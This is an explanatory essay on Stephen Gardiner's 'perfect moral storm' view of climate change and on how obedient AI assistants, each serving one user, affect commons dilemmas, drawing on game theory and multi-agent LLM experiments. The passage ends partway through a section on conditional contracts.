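# Climate change as a perfect moral storm, and what AI assistants serving separate users do to it

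## What is a perfect moral storm, and where do AI assistants enter it?

A perfect moral storm is a situation in which several separate problems converge and together threaten people's ability to act ethically. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, applied the term to climate change in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), a paper in *Environmental Values*, and developed the idea in a 2011 book of the same name. In the paper, he asks why people find it so hard to act on climate change, leaving aside how low emissions should go and how countries should divide what remains. He argues that people might still fail to act even if they had answers to all the hard questions about fairness.

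The image comes from Sebastian Junger's book *The Perfect Storm*, later a Hollywood film, which tells the true story of the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught at sea in three bad storms at once. Gardiner found few definitions of the phrase, so he defined a perfect storm as an unusual convergence of independently harmful factors that will probably have substantial, and possibly catastrophic, results. He calls the climate case a moral storm because its factors damage people's ability to do what they ought to do.

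Gardiner's three factors are the global, intergenerational and theoretical storms. They reinforce one another, as Gardiner (2013) stressed in an essay for Yale Environment 360, so a remedy that would work against one alone can fail when the others are present.

### Three characteristics

Gardiner lists three characteristics of the climate problem and examines them both across space, in the global storm, and across time, in the intergenerational storm.

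*Dispersion of causes and effects* means that an act's effects spread to other places and times instead of staying where the act took place. Carbon dioxide from a car in Seattle mixes into the atmosphere and adds to warming everywhere, so the driver bears only a tiny part of the damage and other people, such as farmers in Bangladesh, bear the rest.

*Fragmentation of agency* means that the harm comes from very many agents with no common structure to unite them. The reviewer of Gardiner's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a person who pays extra for wind power but is more likely to benefit somebody heating a trophy home than to improve the atmosphere. Nobody directs both households, and neither can count on the other.

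*Institutional inadequacy* means that no existing institution can make and enforce the rules needed to address the problem. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments publicly committed to limiting warming to 2 °C but left each country's share of the work to a later system of national pledges. Gardiner complained that the pledges did not come close to meeting the target. The American pledge, a 17 per cent cut on 2005 levels by 2020, rested on legislation that the United States had since abandoned, and no international body could compel it to adopt a substitute.

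### Across space: the global storm

Seen across space, these characteristics describe people and states alive at the same time. Each state emits, the effects reach all of them, and no effective global authority stands above them. Writers on international affairs usually analyse this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse when nobody cooperates. Gardiner puts it in two claims about agents who must decide whether to pollute:

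- **PD1:** Each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which nobody does. Cooperation is collectively rational.
- **PD2:** Each agent who has the power to choose prefers not to restrict her own pollution, whatever the others do. Holding back is individually irrational.

Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions. A cut takes 3 units from the country that makes it and gives 1 unit to each of the ten, including that country. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If none cuts, each gets 0, so PD1 holds. Each country gains 1 and loses 3 from its own cut, so cutting leaves it 2 units worse off whatever the other nine do, and PD2 holds as well. All ten reason this way, so none cuts and each gets 0 instead of 7.

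When the agents share a resource, the dilemma becomes what Garrett Hardin in 1968 called the tragedy of the commons. Every herdsman would prefer that nobody overgraze the pasture, but each overgrazes it anyway, and the pasture fails. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In the example, the ten countries could agree to fine any country that does not cut. If the fine exceeds 2, each country does better by cutting.

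Gardiner grants that agreements of this kind often solve real commons problems, particularly when the parties also deal with each other on other matters, as countries do over trade and security. But several features of climate change make agreement harder. The effects on each country are uncertain, so some governments wonder whether they would be better off in a warmer world, or at least better off than their rivals, which makes them doubt PD1. Existing economies depend on fossil energy, and people with power and money in them resist change. The countries most responsible for emissions are rich and powerful, and the poor countries most exposed to the damage have little means of holding them to account.

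Instead of using the prisoner's dilemma as the only model, the philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler want to model different aspects of the problem with different games, including the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each hunter can catch a hare alone, or all of them can catch a stag together. Everyone prefers the stag, and nobody gains by leaving the hunt if all the others have joined. PD2 is therefore false in this game, and the parties fail only because they doubt that the others will cooperate. Reliable communication might be enough to solve that problem, but parties who gain by defecting need a change in their incentives.

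Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, answered that the stag hunt might become relevant if we could assume that governments cared properly about later generations. If they do not, he added, weak climate agreements may already be the stag for them, because those agreements suit the people they represent. The failure would then be that governments do not properly represent later generations.

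### Across time: the intergenerational storm

Gardiner thinks countries probably favour the people alive now, whereas the usual commons analysis assumes they represent all their citizens, including those not yet born. Once he drops that assumption, the three characteristics look worse.

The effects of emissions are dispersed across time because some of the carbon stays in the atmosphere for so long. Gardiner relied on David Archer's 2005 estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and about 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. Warming also lags behind emissions. Estimates available to Gardiner in 2006 suggested that by 2000 the world was already committed to at least 0.5 °C of warming beyond the 0.6 °C that had occurred. People who wait until the damage is obvious will therefore have already caused much more. Meanwhile,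 most of the benefits of burning fuel go to whoever burns it.

Agency is fragmented across time too. Two hundred states could in principle unite and act as one agent, but the people of 2026 and 2226 cannot, because they never meet. Institutions do little to make up for this. Governments look to the next election, and a pledge for 2030 may fall due under politicians who had no part in making it. Gardiner made this last point in *Short-term Goodies versus Long-term Harm* (2015), an interview with Irene Pedruelo shortly before the Paris climate conference. When she raised the Montreal Protocol, the successful treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, he replied that the ozone problem lacked the profound intergenerational aspect of climate change, or had far less of it.

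Suppose the costs and total benefits in the ten-country example stay the same, but four-fifths of the benefit of each cut arrives after everyone now alive has died. The living then receive 0.2 from each cut instead of 1. If all ten countries cut, each country's present citizens gain 2 at a cost of 3, leaving them worse off by 1 than if nobody had acted, so PD1 fails. Even if a treaty could be perfectly enforced, nobody now living would have a self-interested reason to sign it.

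That is a simplified version of Gardiner's own conclusion, that present populations may have no motive to set up a fully adequate global regime because one is probably not in their interests. Overlap between generations and affection for grandchildren make the problem less severe, though Gardiner doubts that overlap removes the basic problem. He isolates the incentive in a model of generations that do not overlap, the Pure Intergenerational Problem, and in the book he calls the resulting relation between present and future people the "tyranny of the contemporary". A government can therefore work hard at international cooperation and still do little for the future. Countries that bargain only for their living citizens also face a commons problem, but solving it probably requires much smaller cuts than a solution that counted future people too.

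### Weak theory and moral corruption

The theoretical storm is the weakness of our best theories on the issues that climate change raises: scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, the value of animals and nature, and how to treat people whose very existence depends on what we choose now. Still, in the Yale essay, Gardiner calls it a fairly secure intuition that imposing catastrophe on the future for the sake of modest benefits is indefensible. When people turn to the details, arguments that have merit in other settings can distract them from that intuition. Some economists, for example, hold that future people should pay more because they will be richer. Gardiner asks whether anyone may assume that they will be richer in a climate catastrophe, and why they should clean up somebody else's mess even if they are. The 2011 book also names an ecological storm, in which people pass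 harm on to other species, though its table of contents gives separate parts only to the global, intergenerational and theoretical storms.

Gardiner's greatest fear about the convergence is moral corruption, a distortion of moral thinking that lets people exploit others without admitting it, especially to themselves. A person facing several hard problems can always focus on the one that excuses delay, and this selective attention is one of eight such strategies on Gardiner's list. He extends the suspicion to scholarship, suggesting that the global storm may be the favourite model of climate change partly because it leaves out future people, which is convenient for the people who use it. When a critic defended the good faith of scientists working on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), Gardiner replied that he was much more concerned with protecting public discourse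 than with assigning blame. He suggested that where a discussion is prone to corruption, the intentions of the people who supply the arguments may make little difference. The same would apply to arguments from a machine that has no intentions.

### Where the assistant comes in

Gardiner's agents are people, firms and states who make their own decisions, with whatever human advisers they can afford. Many of them can now hand part of the work to an AI assistant. This is a computer system, usually based on a large language model, that takes instructions in ordinary language and then searches, plans, drafts, negotiates or buys for somebody. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, a term from law and economics. An *obedient assistant* faithfully carries out its principal's instructions and pursues only that principal's aims.

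Suppose a family of four asks its AI assistant to book two weeks by the sea, within a budget and with as little travelling as possible. The assistant compares hundreds of combinations and books direct flights, without considering emissions because the family did not mention them. Had the family asked for the trip with the lowest emissions, the assistant would have searched just as thoroughly for trains. An obedient assistant's effect on the climate therefore depends on what its user wants and thinks to mention.

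An oil company planning a well will use its assistant differently. It reads the geological surveys, compares drilling designs, schedules the rig and drafts the permit application. The company wants to keep costs down, drill safely and comply with the law, and a good assistant helps with all three. Most of the carbon dioxide will come from customers burning the oil over the decades the well produces, and none of those customers instructs the assistant.

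A ministry preparing for a climate summit asks an assistant for an analysis of the other delegations, a draft pledge and wording that keeps its government's options open. The assistant's principal is harder to identify here. The ministry acts for a country, which might mean its present voters or all its future citizens, and an obedient assistant has no authority to decide which. It works from the ministry's view of the national interest, and if Gardiner is right about how governments see their interests, that view favours people alive now.

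The assistant does not malfunction in any of these cases. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them, which an obedient assistant by definition does not do. Any harm it helps to cause falls on third parties. Real products fit this definition only roughly, because developers train commercial assistants to refuse some requests and to volunteer some advice. The idealisation helps isolate the question of what happens to a collective problem when each party gets excellent help in pursuing its own ends.

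A stronger claim is that a machine could never supply the missing moral concern. *The perfect technological storm* (2024), a paper on AI and moral complacency, draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between "reckoning" and "judgment". On this view, machines are very good at reckoning but lack the kind of normative commitments that humans have. That may be right, but the argument about obedient assistants does not depend on it, because an assistant that had its own commitments but set them aside whenever they conflicted with its principal's aims would book the same flights as an assistant that had none.

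Handing over a task also raises the question of who remains responsible for it. Gardiner's account of political authority helps here, although he was not writing about machines. In his replies to critics, he argues that citizens delegate many of their responsibilities to governments, and that the better governments discharge them, the less citizens notice them. When the delegation fails, the responsibility returns to the citizens. If the whole police force of upstate New York resigned, the state and then the federal government would have to restore order in Albany. If they failed too, ordinary citizens would have to press them to do their job or set up institutions that would. A household that asks an obedient assistant to plan its holiday passes on the search, but the assistant has no duty to outsiders that could take over the household's own. The household may still feel that somebody has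 dealt with the matter.

A fair comparison keeps the principals and their aims fixed and considers only how each of Gardiner's conditions changes when assistants do the work. The ten countries, with their original payoffs, give a rough picture. If ten assistants each advise against a cut because it would lose their country 2, the countries end at 0, as they did before, and the dilemma is unchanged. If assistants make oil cheaper to find, so that giving it up costs 5 instead of 3, the dilemma gets worse, because each country now loses 4 by cutting and a treaty needs a penalty twice as large to hold. But if assistants bring down the cost of clean energy until a cut costs less than 1, every country gains by cutting whatever the others do, and PD2 no longer holds. Assistants might also leave the payoffs alone and make it easier to detect and punish cheating, which would ease institutional inadequacy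 without changing the temptation to pollute.

A technology could weaken one condition while worsening another. For example, it could help states enforce a treaty and, in the same years, help them write one that requires no sacrifice from people alive today. We therefore need to ask separately whether an obedient assistant reproduces, worsens or weakens each condition.

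## Do assistants that each serve one user use up what everyone shares?

Suppose each of ten people can do something that gives them 4 but takes 0.5 from everyone in the group, themselves included, such as taking an extra flight or pumping from a shared well for an extra night. Whoever does it ends up 3.5 better off than if they had refrained, however many of the others do the same. The group is worse off, because the ten lose 5 in total while that person gains only 4.

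| Number of others who do it | Her result if she does it | Her result if she refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −1 | −4.5 |

If all ten do it, each ends at minus 1, whereas each would end at 0 if all refrained. If only one refrains, she ends at minus 4.5. Both claims in Gardiner's prisoner's dilemma are true here. Everyone prefers universal restraint to universal indulgence (PD1), and nobody gains from her own restraint (PD2).

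Now each of the ten asks an obedient assistant to decide for her. Every assistant calculates that doing it beats refraining by 3.5 in each row, and does it. The ten end at minus 1, as they would have without help. No assistant has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone, and a more intelligent one would reach the same answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) warns more generally that assistants that each optimise for their own user can leave all users worse off.

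Assistants can also create a dilemma where there was none, because people leave many profitable things undone when they are tedious. If the act took an evening of forms and phone calls, and each user valued her evening at 4, doing it would leave her 0.5 worse off. Nobody would do it, and all ten would stay at 0. If an assistant could do the work in a minute, nothing would hold the users back. Each would gladly use it, and all ten would end at minus 1.

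*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service which slows down when it gets too many requests. Each assistant can send requests freely or hold back. They act too fast and too often for anyone to approve single requests, so users control only the general instruction. Someone who considered each request might notice that the service was struggling, but someone who gives one instruction in the morning has no chance to. Something similar has already happened with crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect training data. Willis and colleagues report that crawlers competing to download from small code-hosting websites accidentally knocked some of them offline.

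The ten assistants in the example do exactly what their users' self-interest requires. Real language models have tendencies from training, and how closely these match the assistants' behavior in the example is an empirical question.

### A reserve that could have lasted

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is a stock that many can use, but whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) was an early test of whether groups of language-model agents can look after such a resource, and most groups could not. It left open when the groups start to fail and whether the agents could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) describes an experiment designed to answer both questions.

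Four agents, all copies of one model, each ran a household that generated electricity by day and used it at night. Every household fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours short each night and could draw the difference from a shared reserve, so covering all four shortfalls took 11 kilowatt-hours a round. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full, much as a fish population grows fastest at about half its maximum size. An agent could also cut some of its household's demand or put part of its daytime surplus into the reserve.

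The researchers told each agent to keep its own household's electricity going throughout the run. They told the agents that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce what the group could draw later, but did not tell them to preserve it or to cooperate. The agents could not talk to each other and did not know the run would stop after 24 rounds.

The conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled. As long as it could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours a round at its maximum rate, groups of each model tested (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite) kept it at or very near a healthy level. When the maximum rate was 9.17, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. Households then had to use the utility grid, and they drew 93 to 99 per cent of that grid energy in the second half of the run.

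A small cut in use would have saved the reserve. At 9.17, the four households together wanted 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round more than the reserve could replace. That is less than half a kilowatt-hour each, out of the 10 that each used every night.

To find out whether selfishness explains the failure, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what households would do if each looked ahead but cared only about its own supply. A household that gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the round before left the reserve intact. At 90 per cent it drained the reserve, and the models' actual behaviour came close to that. The calculation is approximate, since it lets a household choose only a constant fraction to draw, contribute or switch off. Still, it suggests that the agents served their own households badly, and that a better assistant would have drawn less even while caring about only one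 of the four households.

This failure differs from the one in the ten-user example, where every user does gain by acting and a better assistant changes nothing. It is also easier to repair, at least in principle, because the household that overdraws later runs short itself. Far-sighted selfishness doesn't prevent overuse when the shortage falls on someone else, as it does when people alive now pass harm to later generations.

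Letting the models reason at greater length did not reliably help either. Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level dropped from 46 to 10 per cent, but the other two models showed no clear change. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the result, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. It also used a single prompt and small models, in groups of identical copies.

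### A fair share, needed or not

In a different kind of game, agents have made the opposite error. Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 as a laboratory model of preventing dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all of those units with probability *p*. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round.

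If all six pay a fair share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.1, paying nothing yields 36 on average, so a group that cares only about average winnings should accept the risk. When *p* is 0.9, paying nothing yields 4 on average, so the same group should make sure it reaches the target.

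Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models also respond to risk, using 3,950 games with the same rules, and found that they mostly do not. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about a fair share at every risk above zero. The exception, Grok 4.20, paid far more than it needed to, and much of that went into pools that had already reached the target.

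Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and a payment could do nobody any good, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain those payments. They look like a default, meaning what an assistant does when its user has not said what to do. The original prompt gave the player no goal, though it said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split.

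Huynh and colleagues tried several ways of shifting the default. Deleting the hints about an equal split did not lower any model's payments. When they replaced the moral language with neutral wording (the "climate account" became a shared account), most models still paid at zero risk. They then kept the neutral wording and told each player that it was in a paid experiment and cared only about its own final cash payoff. The table gives the average number of units, out of 40, that each player paid in.

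| Model | No goal stated, zero risk | No goal stated, risks of 0.1 and 0.9 pooled | Own payoff only, zero risk | Own payoff only, risk of 0.1 | Own payoff only, risk of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
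| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With that one addition, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk, and Qwen3-235B paid much less at every level. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk, as a player who cares about average winnings should. Claude and Gemini still paid their 20 units at a risk of 0.1, where a player who pays nothing keeps 36 on average. A very cautious player might prefer a certain 20, so this is not clearly a mistake. But when the researchers separately asked which strategy earned more on average, three of the models mostly answered correctly and still did not change what they paid.

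These models are therefore not strictly obedient assistants. They tend to share burdens equally, though a user can weaken this tendency by saying explicitly that she cares only about herself. It is somewhat reassuring that many users will never say so. But the models contribute the same amount whatever the danger. In the low-risk games, sharing equally cost every player money without bringing the group enough benefit to justify it, and the models would presumably not contribute more as the danger grew. Huynh and colleagues also tested only one wording of the selfish instruction.

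### Assistants that meet others unlike themselves

Users will not all run the same model, and models differ widely in how they treat a shared pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and let them choose how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and was then split equally among its members. When all seven share one pool, each token returns only about 0.23 to its contributor, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. Agents could also join a pool whose members could punish and reward one another, which is relevant to whether assistants can bargain.

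Older models that answer directly contributed most. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people averaged in the experiment on which the researchers based their game. None of the four direct-answer models produced any free-riders, defined as agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview free-rode 51 per cent of the time.

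Later evidence complicates the idea that models will converge on the selfish answer in the ten-user table as they get better at reasoning. Even in the 2025 experiment, o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting produced no free-riders. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between 1.5 per cent of the time (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot versions. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8. A user who accepts an upgrade could therefore go from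 an assistant that usually cooperates to one that hardly ever does, without changing her instructions.

Differences between models matter most when the models share a pool. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen agent in a group with five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, which contribute exactly their fair share. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If Qwen contributes 18 units and the other five agents contribute 20 each, the pool holds 118 units, 2 short of the target.

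Qwen's skipped payment also leaves its own user worse off. At a risk of 0.9, the agent that keeps back 2 units ends with an average of 2.2 instead of 20, and its partners end with 2. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 tend to pay more than they need to, so they could make up for the same skipped payment. A group of assistants that each pay exactly their share is more fragile than it looks, because it has no margin if one of them fails to pay.

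Within that ruined group, though, Qwen's user still has slightly more than the others (2.2 against 2). Players in one game share the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less generally ends up with more than whoever contributes more. If people choose their assistants by how well their neighbours' assistants have done, assistants that contribute less can spread.

Huynh and colleagues simulated a process in which agents tend to copy the models that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games at a risk of 0.9, against 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, playing in randomly mixed groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In this larger population, an agent can also compare itself with members of groups that reached the target and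 kept their money. At low risk, copying favoured Qwen in both populations. These rankings held up under several checks, but not when the pressure to copy was weak or when one of the candidate models was missing.

Willis and colleagues ran a larger version and got a bleaker result. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn the strategies into code, which produced 9,216 programs. They instructed the models to be either collective-minded (altruistic or prosocial, for example) or selfish when writing the strategies. A simulated population of 512 users then played the games, compared results and tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction had earned more.

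In groups of four, collective instructions survived fairly well in two of the three games. In the common-pool game, where players harvest a stock that regrows, 56 per cent of users ended up with collective instructions, and the groups achieved 91 per cent of the best possible total, where 0 is the worst possible. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over every time, and the groups achieved 15 per cent of the best possible total in the common-pool game, 23 per cent in a collective-risk game and 4 per cent in a public goods game.

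This is consistent with Huynh and colleagues' finding that larger numbers helped, because they enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. Cooperation does best where there are many small groups, some of which do well enough for others to imitate. A contribution also returns more to the contributor in a small group. In the public goods game, where contributions double before the group shares them out, each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

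Both results look unfavourable for the climate. All emitters share one atmosphere, so they form a single enormous group with no more successful group to copy. A village fishery or a shared computing service looks more like the favourable cases. Willis and colleagues describe where the pressure to copy would push a population, but they do not forecast whether, or how fast, real users would go there. Their simulated users switch assistants on results alone, with no brand loyalty and no cost of switching. The outcome also depended on the model as well as the instruction. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated enough for the public goods game to go fairly well even in groups where everybody used one, while groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies did about as badly as the rules allowed.

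### People who let an agent play for them

Studies in which language models play alone, or copies copy other copies, leave out the person who gives the instruction, and she may not want what a self-interested player wants. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) had people delegate their decisions in an experimental collective-risk game to an artificial agent, and cooperation went up. The journal article, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), has the same result in its title.

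One plausible reason is that a person who delegates the whole game has to choose a policy for all ten rounds at once. She thinks about the target before she has anything to resent, and she cannot drop out on impulse in the last round, as Qwen tends to do. If that is right, delegation helps here for the same reason it looked dangerous in the case of the overloaded online service, because the person gives up control over single decisions. Whether that is good depends on whether her general policy is more generous than her judgement in the moment would have been.

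The experiment fits the definition of an obedient assistant better than the language-model games do, because its agents carry out what particular people want. Those people seem to have wanted the group to succeed, which suggests that the ten-user result depends as much on the users as on the assistants. If the ten care about each other, or only about keeping their word, faithful assistants will act on that too. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, some users began with collective instructions and others with selfish ones, and in large groups the collective ones became less common as users copied successful neighbours. The delegation experiment does not show whether generosity would survive if participants could see, round after round, that stingier people had kept more money.

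Domingos and colleagues also found that participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less to the common effort, when in fact cooperation rose when people delegated to them. Someone who expects the other five assistants to hold back has a reason to tell her own to do the same. When the risk is high, that could make a group miss the target even though all its members wanted to reach it.

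In a later experiment by the same group, people wrote the instructions themselves. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, concluded that people get the delegates' task right but not exactly right. That imprecision matters more here than in many games, because a group that ends 2 units below the target faces the same catastrophe as a group that contributed nothing.

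### Is climate change that kind of game?

The games in these experiments are not all prisoner's dilemmas. In the ten-user example, refraining is never in a user's own interest. In the collective-risk game at a risk of 0.9, a player whose five partners each pay 20 does best by paying 20 too, since she then keeps 20, compared with an average of 4 if she pays nothing. If her partners pay nothing, she does best by paying nothing, because she cannot reach the target alone. Each pattern is stable once everyone follows it, so the game resembles the stag hunt that Smead and Sandler raised in response to Gardiner.

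According to Smead and Sandler, solving a prisoner's dilemma shows how cooperation can last once it exists, while solving a stag hunt shows how people stuck in a worse arrangement can reach a better one. Gardiner disputes this division because solutions to the prisoner's dilemma often help to start cooperation as well. He accepts that different games can describe different aspects of the climate problem, but insists that they are rivals for any single aspect, since a situation cannot be a prisoner's dilemma and another game at the same time and in the same respect. Anyone who wants to use game theory to guide policy has to choose which game applies and defend that choice.

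Whether climate change is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt makes a large difference to what we should expect from assistants. In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about what other parties will do is useless to an obedient assistant, because its advice is the same whatever they do. In a stag hunt, the whole problem is getting that information. If an assistant could establish that the other parties' assistants were going to cooperate, it would advise its user to join them, purely in her own interest. People's low expectations of artificial agents would then be among the main obstacles, and an obedient assistant could help to remove them without caring about anybody else.

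Many games besides these two could describe climate negotiations. In *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) went through the 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. They judged 25 of them potentially relevant to climate negotiations, including the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and a game without conflict, in which both sides do best by cutting emissions. They thought a coordination game best fit the science at the time, and suspected that the main barrier to an agreement was leading governments' failure to grasp how serious the risk is. If they are right, an assistant that explained the science clearly to a finance minister would be doing most of what is needed.

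Gardiner thinks that this gets the problem wrong. The two economists assume that countries gain no economic or geopolitical advantage when both pollute instead of both cutting back. That rules out the possibility that people alive now gain at the expense of people not yet born. He allows that if governments did represent future citizens properly, they might be so strongly motivated that the game would no longer involve any conflict, and no weak policy would look rational to them. But he declines to predict what game they would play, because that would depend on institutions that do not exist yet. An assistant that tells a minister the truth about warming will change the minister's advice only if her own aims make the truth matter.

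Despite Gardiner's criticism, the ten-user example still works for harm among people alive at the same time, such as ten farmers sharing one aquifer. It works much less well for two hundred governments bargaining over emissions, because the worst effects will come after all their current citizens are dead.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger criticize the free-riding model on other grounds. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018), they drew on quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the model weak compared with its influence. They argue that climate politics is mainly a distributive conflict, a fight over who wins and who pays. In *Comment*, a response in *Global Environmental Politics*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) set out the two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger attribute to the free-riding model: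 that countries will match one another's policies, and that they will do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free-riding.

The first prediction does not follow from every version of the model. In the ten-country example, cutting leaves a country worse off whatever the others do, so it has no reason to match their cuts. The second prediction does follow, so action without a treaty is stronger evidence against the model. A country that cuts anyway must be getting something the example leaves out, perhaps cleaner air in its cities or the support of an industry that profits from the change. Free-riding could still be one of several obstacles, but it would not be the main thing to explain.

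If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, what matters is whether assistants give more help to a policy's winners or its losers. A cement company's obedient assistant will read a draft carbon rule the day it appears, find its weak points and write the objection. This helps the company win the fight over the rule, rather than free-ride on others' restraint.

Suppose a rule would cost a company 30 and benefit each of 100 households by 1, for a net gain of 70 to the community. Each letter to the regulator shifts the chance that the rule passes by one percentage point, and writing one takes effort worth 0.2. A letter is worth 0.3 to the company, so it writes. A letter is worth only 0.01 to a household, so no household writes. This is a familiar way for a small group with a lot at stake to defeat a large group whose members each have little at stake. If assistants reduce the effort to 0.005, writing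 becomes worthwhile for every household, even if people are as selfish as before. But the company's letters also take less effort, and each extra one is worth thirty times as much to the company as an extra letter is to a household.

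## Can assistants bargain their users into restraint?

Gardiner argues that climate change suffers from institutional inadequacy because no existing body could impose sanctions on emitters. But people sometimes settle disputes over harms without an authority telling them what to do. AI assistants might let them do so far more often by finding the other parties, negotiating for hours and drafting the contract.

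### Coase's idea

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. Suppose one of the ten users from the previous section is considering an extra flight that gives her 4 and takes 0.5 from each of the ten, including her. If she flies, she gains 3.5 and the other nine lose 4.5 between them. If she has a right to fly, the nine can pay her 4 to stay at home, which leaves both sides better off than if she flew. If the nine have a right to be spared the harm, she must pay them at least 4.5 for permission, which is more than the flight is worth to her, so she stays at home unpaid. She stays at home in both cases, and the right affects only whether the nine pay her.

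In practice the nine never make the offer, because they would have to find each other, agree on shares and draw up terms to save only 0.5 between them. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list the main ones as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and expect AI agents to do all four very cheaply. An agent is limited by computing power rather than patience, so it can also hold out longer than a person and run many negotiations at once. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, already writes that AI "is collapsing" these costs.

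Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, makes the most developed version of the hopeful case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their assistant sets a price for diesel trucks entering the street, and a delivery firm's assistant either pays it or chooses another route. When a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's assistants drop the price, whereas a ban on traffic would treat her trip the same as a frivolous one.

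Krier also thinks assistants could organise people who each have too little at stake to organise themselves. If a factory proposes to raise its emissions, the assistants of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost immediately and name a single price. Easier letter-writing still left each of the 100 households in the carbon-rule example with only 1 at stake against the company's 30, but a coalition of those households would have 100 at stake.

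### Ten conditional promises

Suppose each of the ten assistants offers the others the same contract, under which its user refrains if the other nine sign and the contract lapses otherwise. If all ten sign, each user ends at 0 instead of minus 1. If anyone stays out, those who signed have lost nothing, so a user who cares only about herself has good reason to sign.

She might still prefer that the others go ahead without her. If only some users sign and refrain, the results are as follows.

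| Users who refrain | Result for each of them | Result for each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none left |
| 9 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

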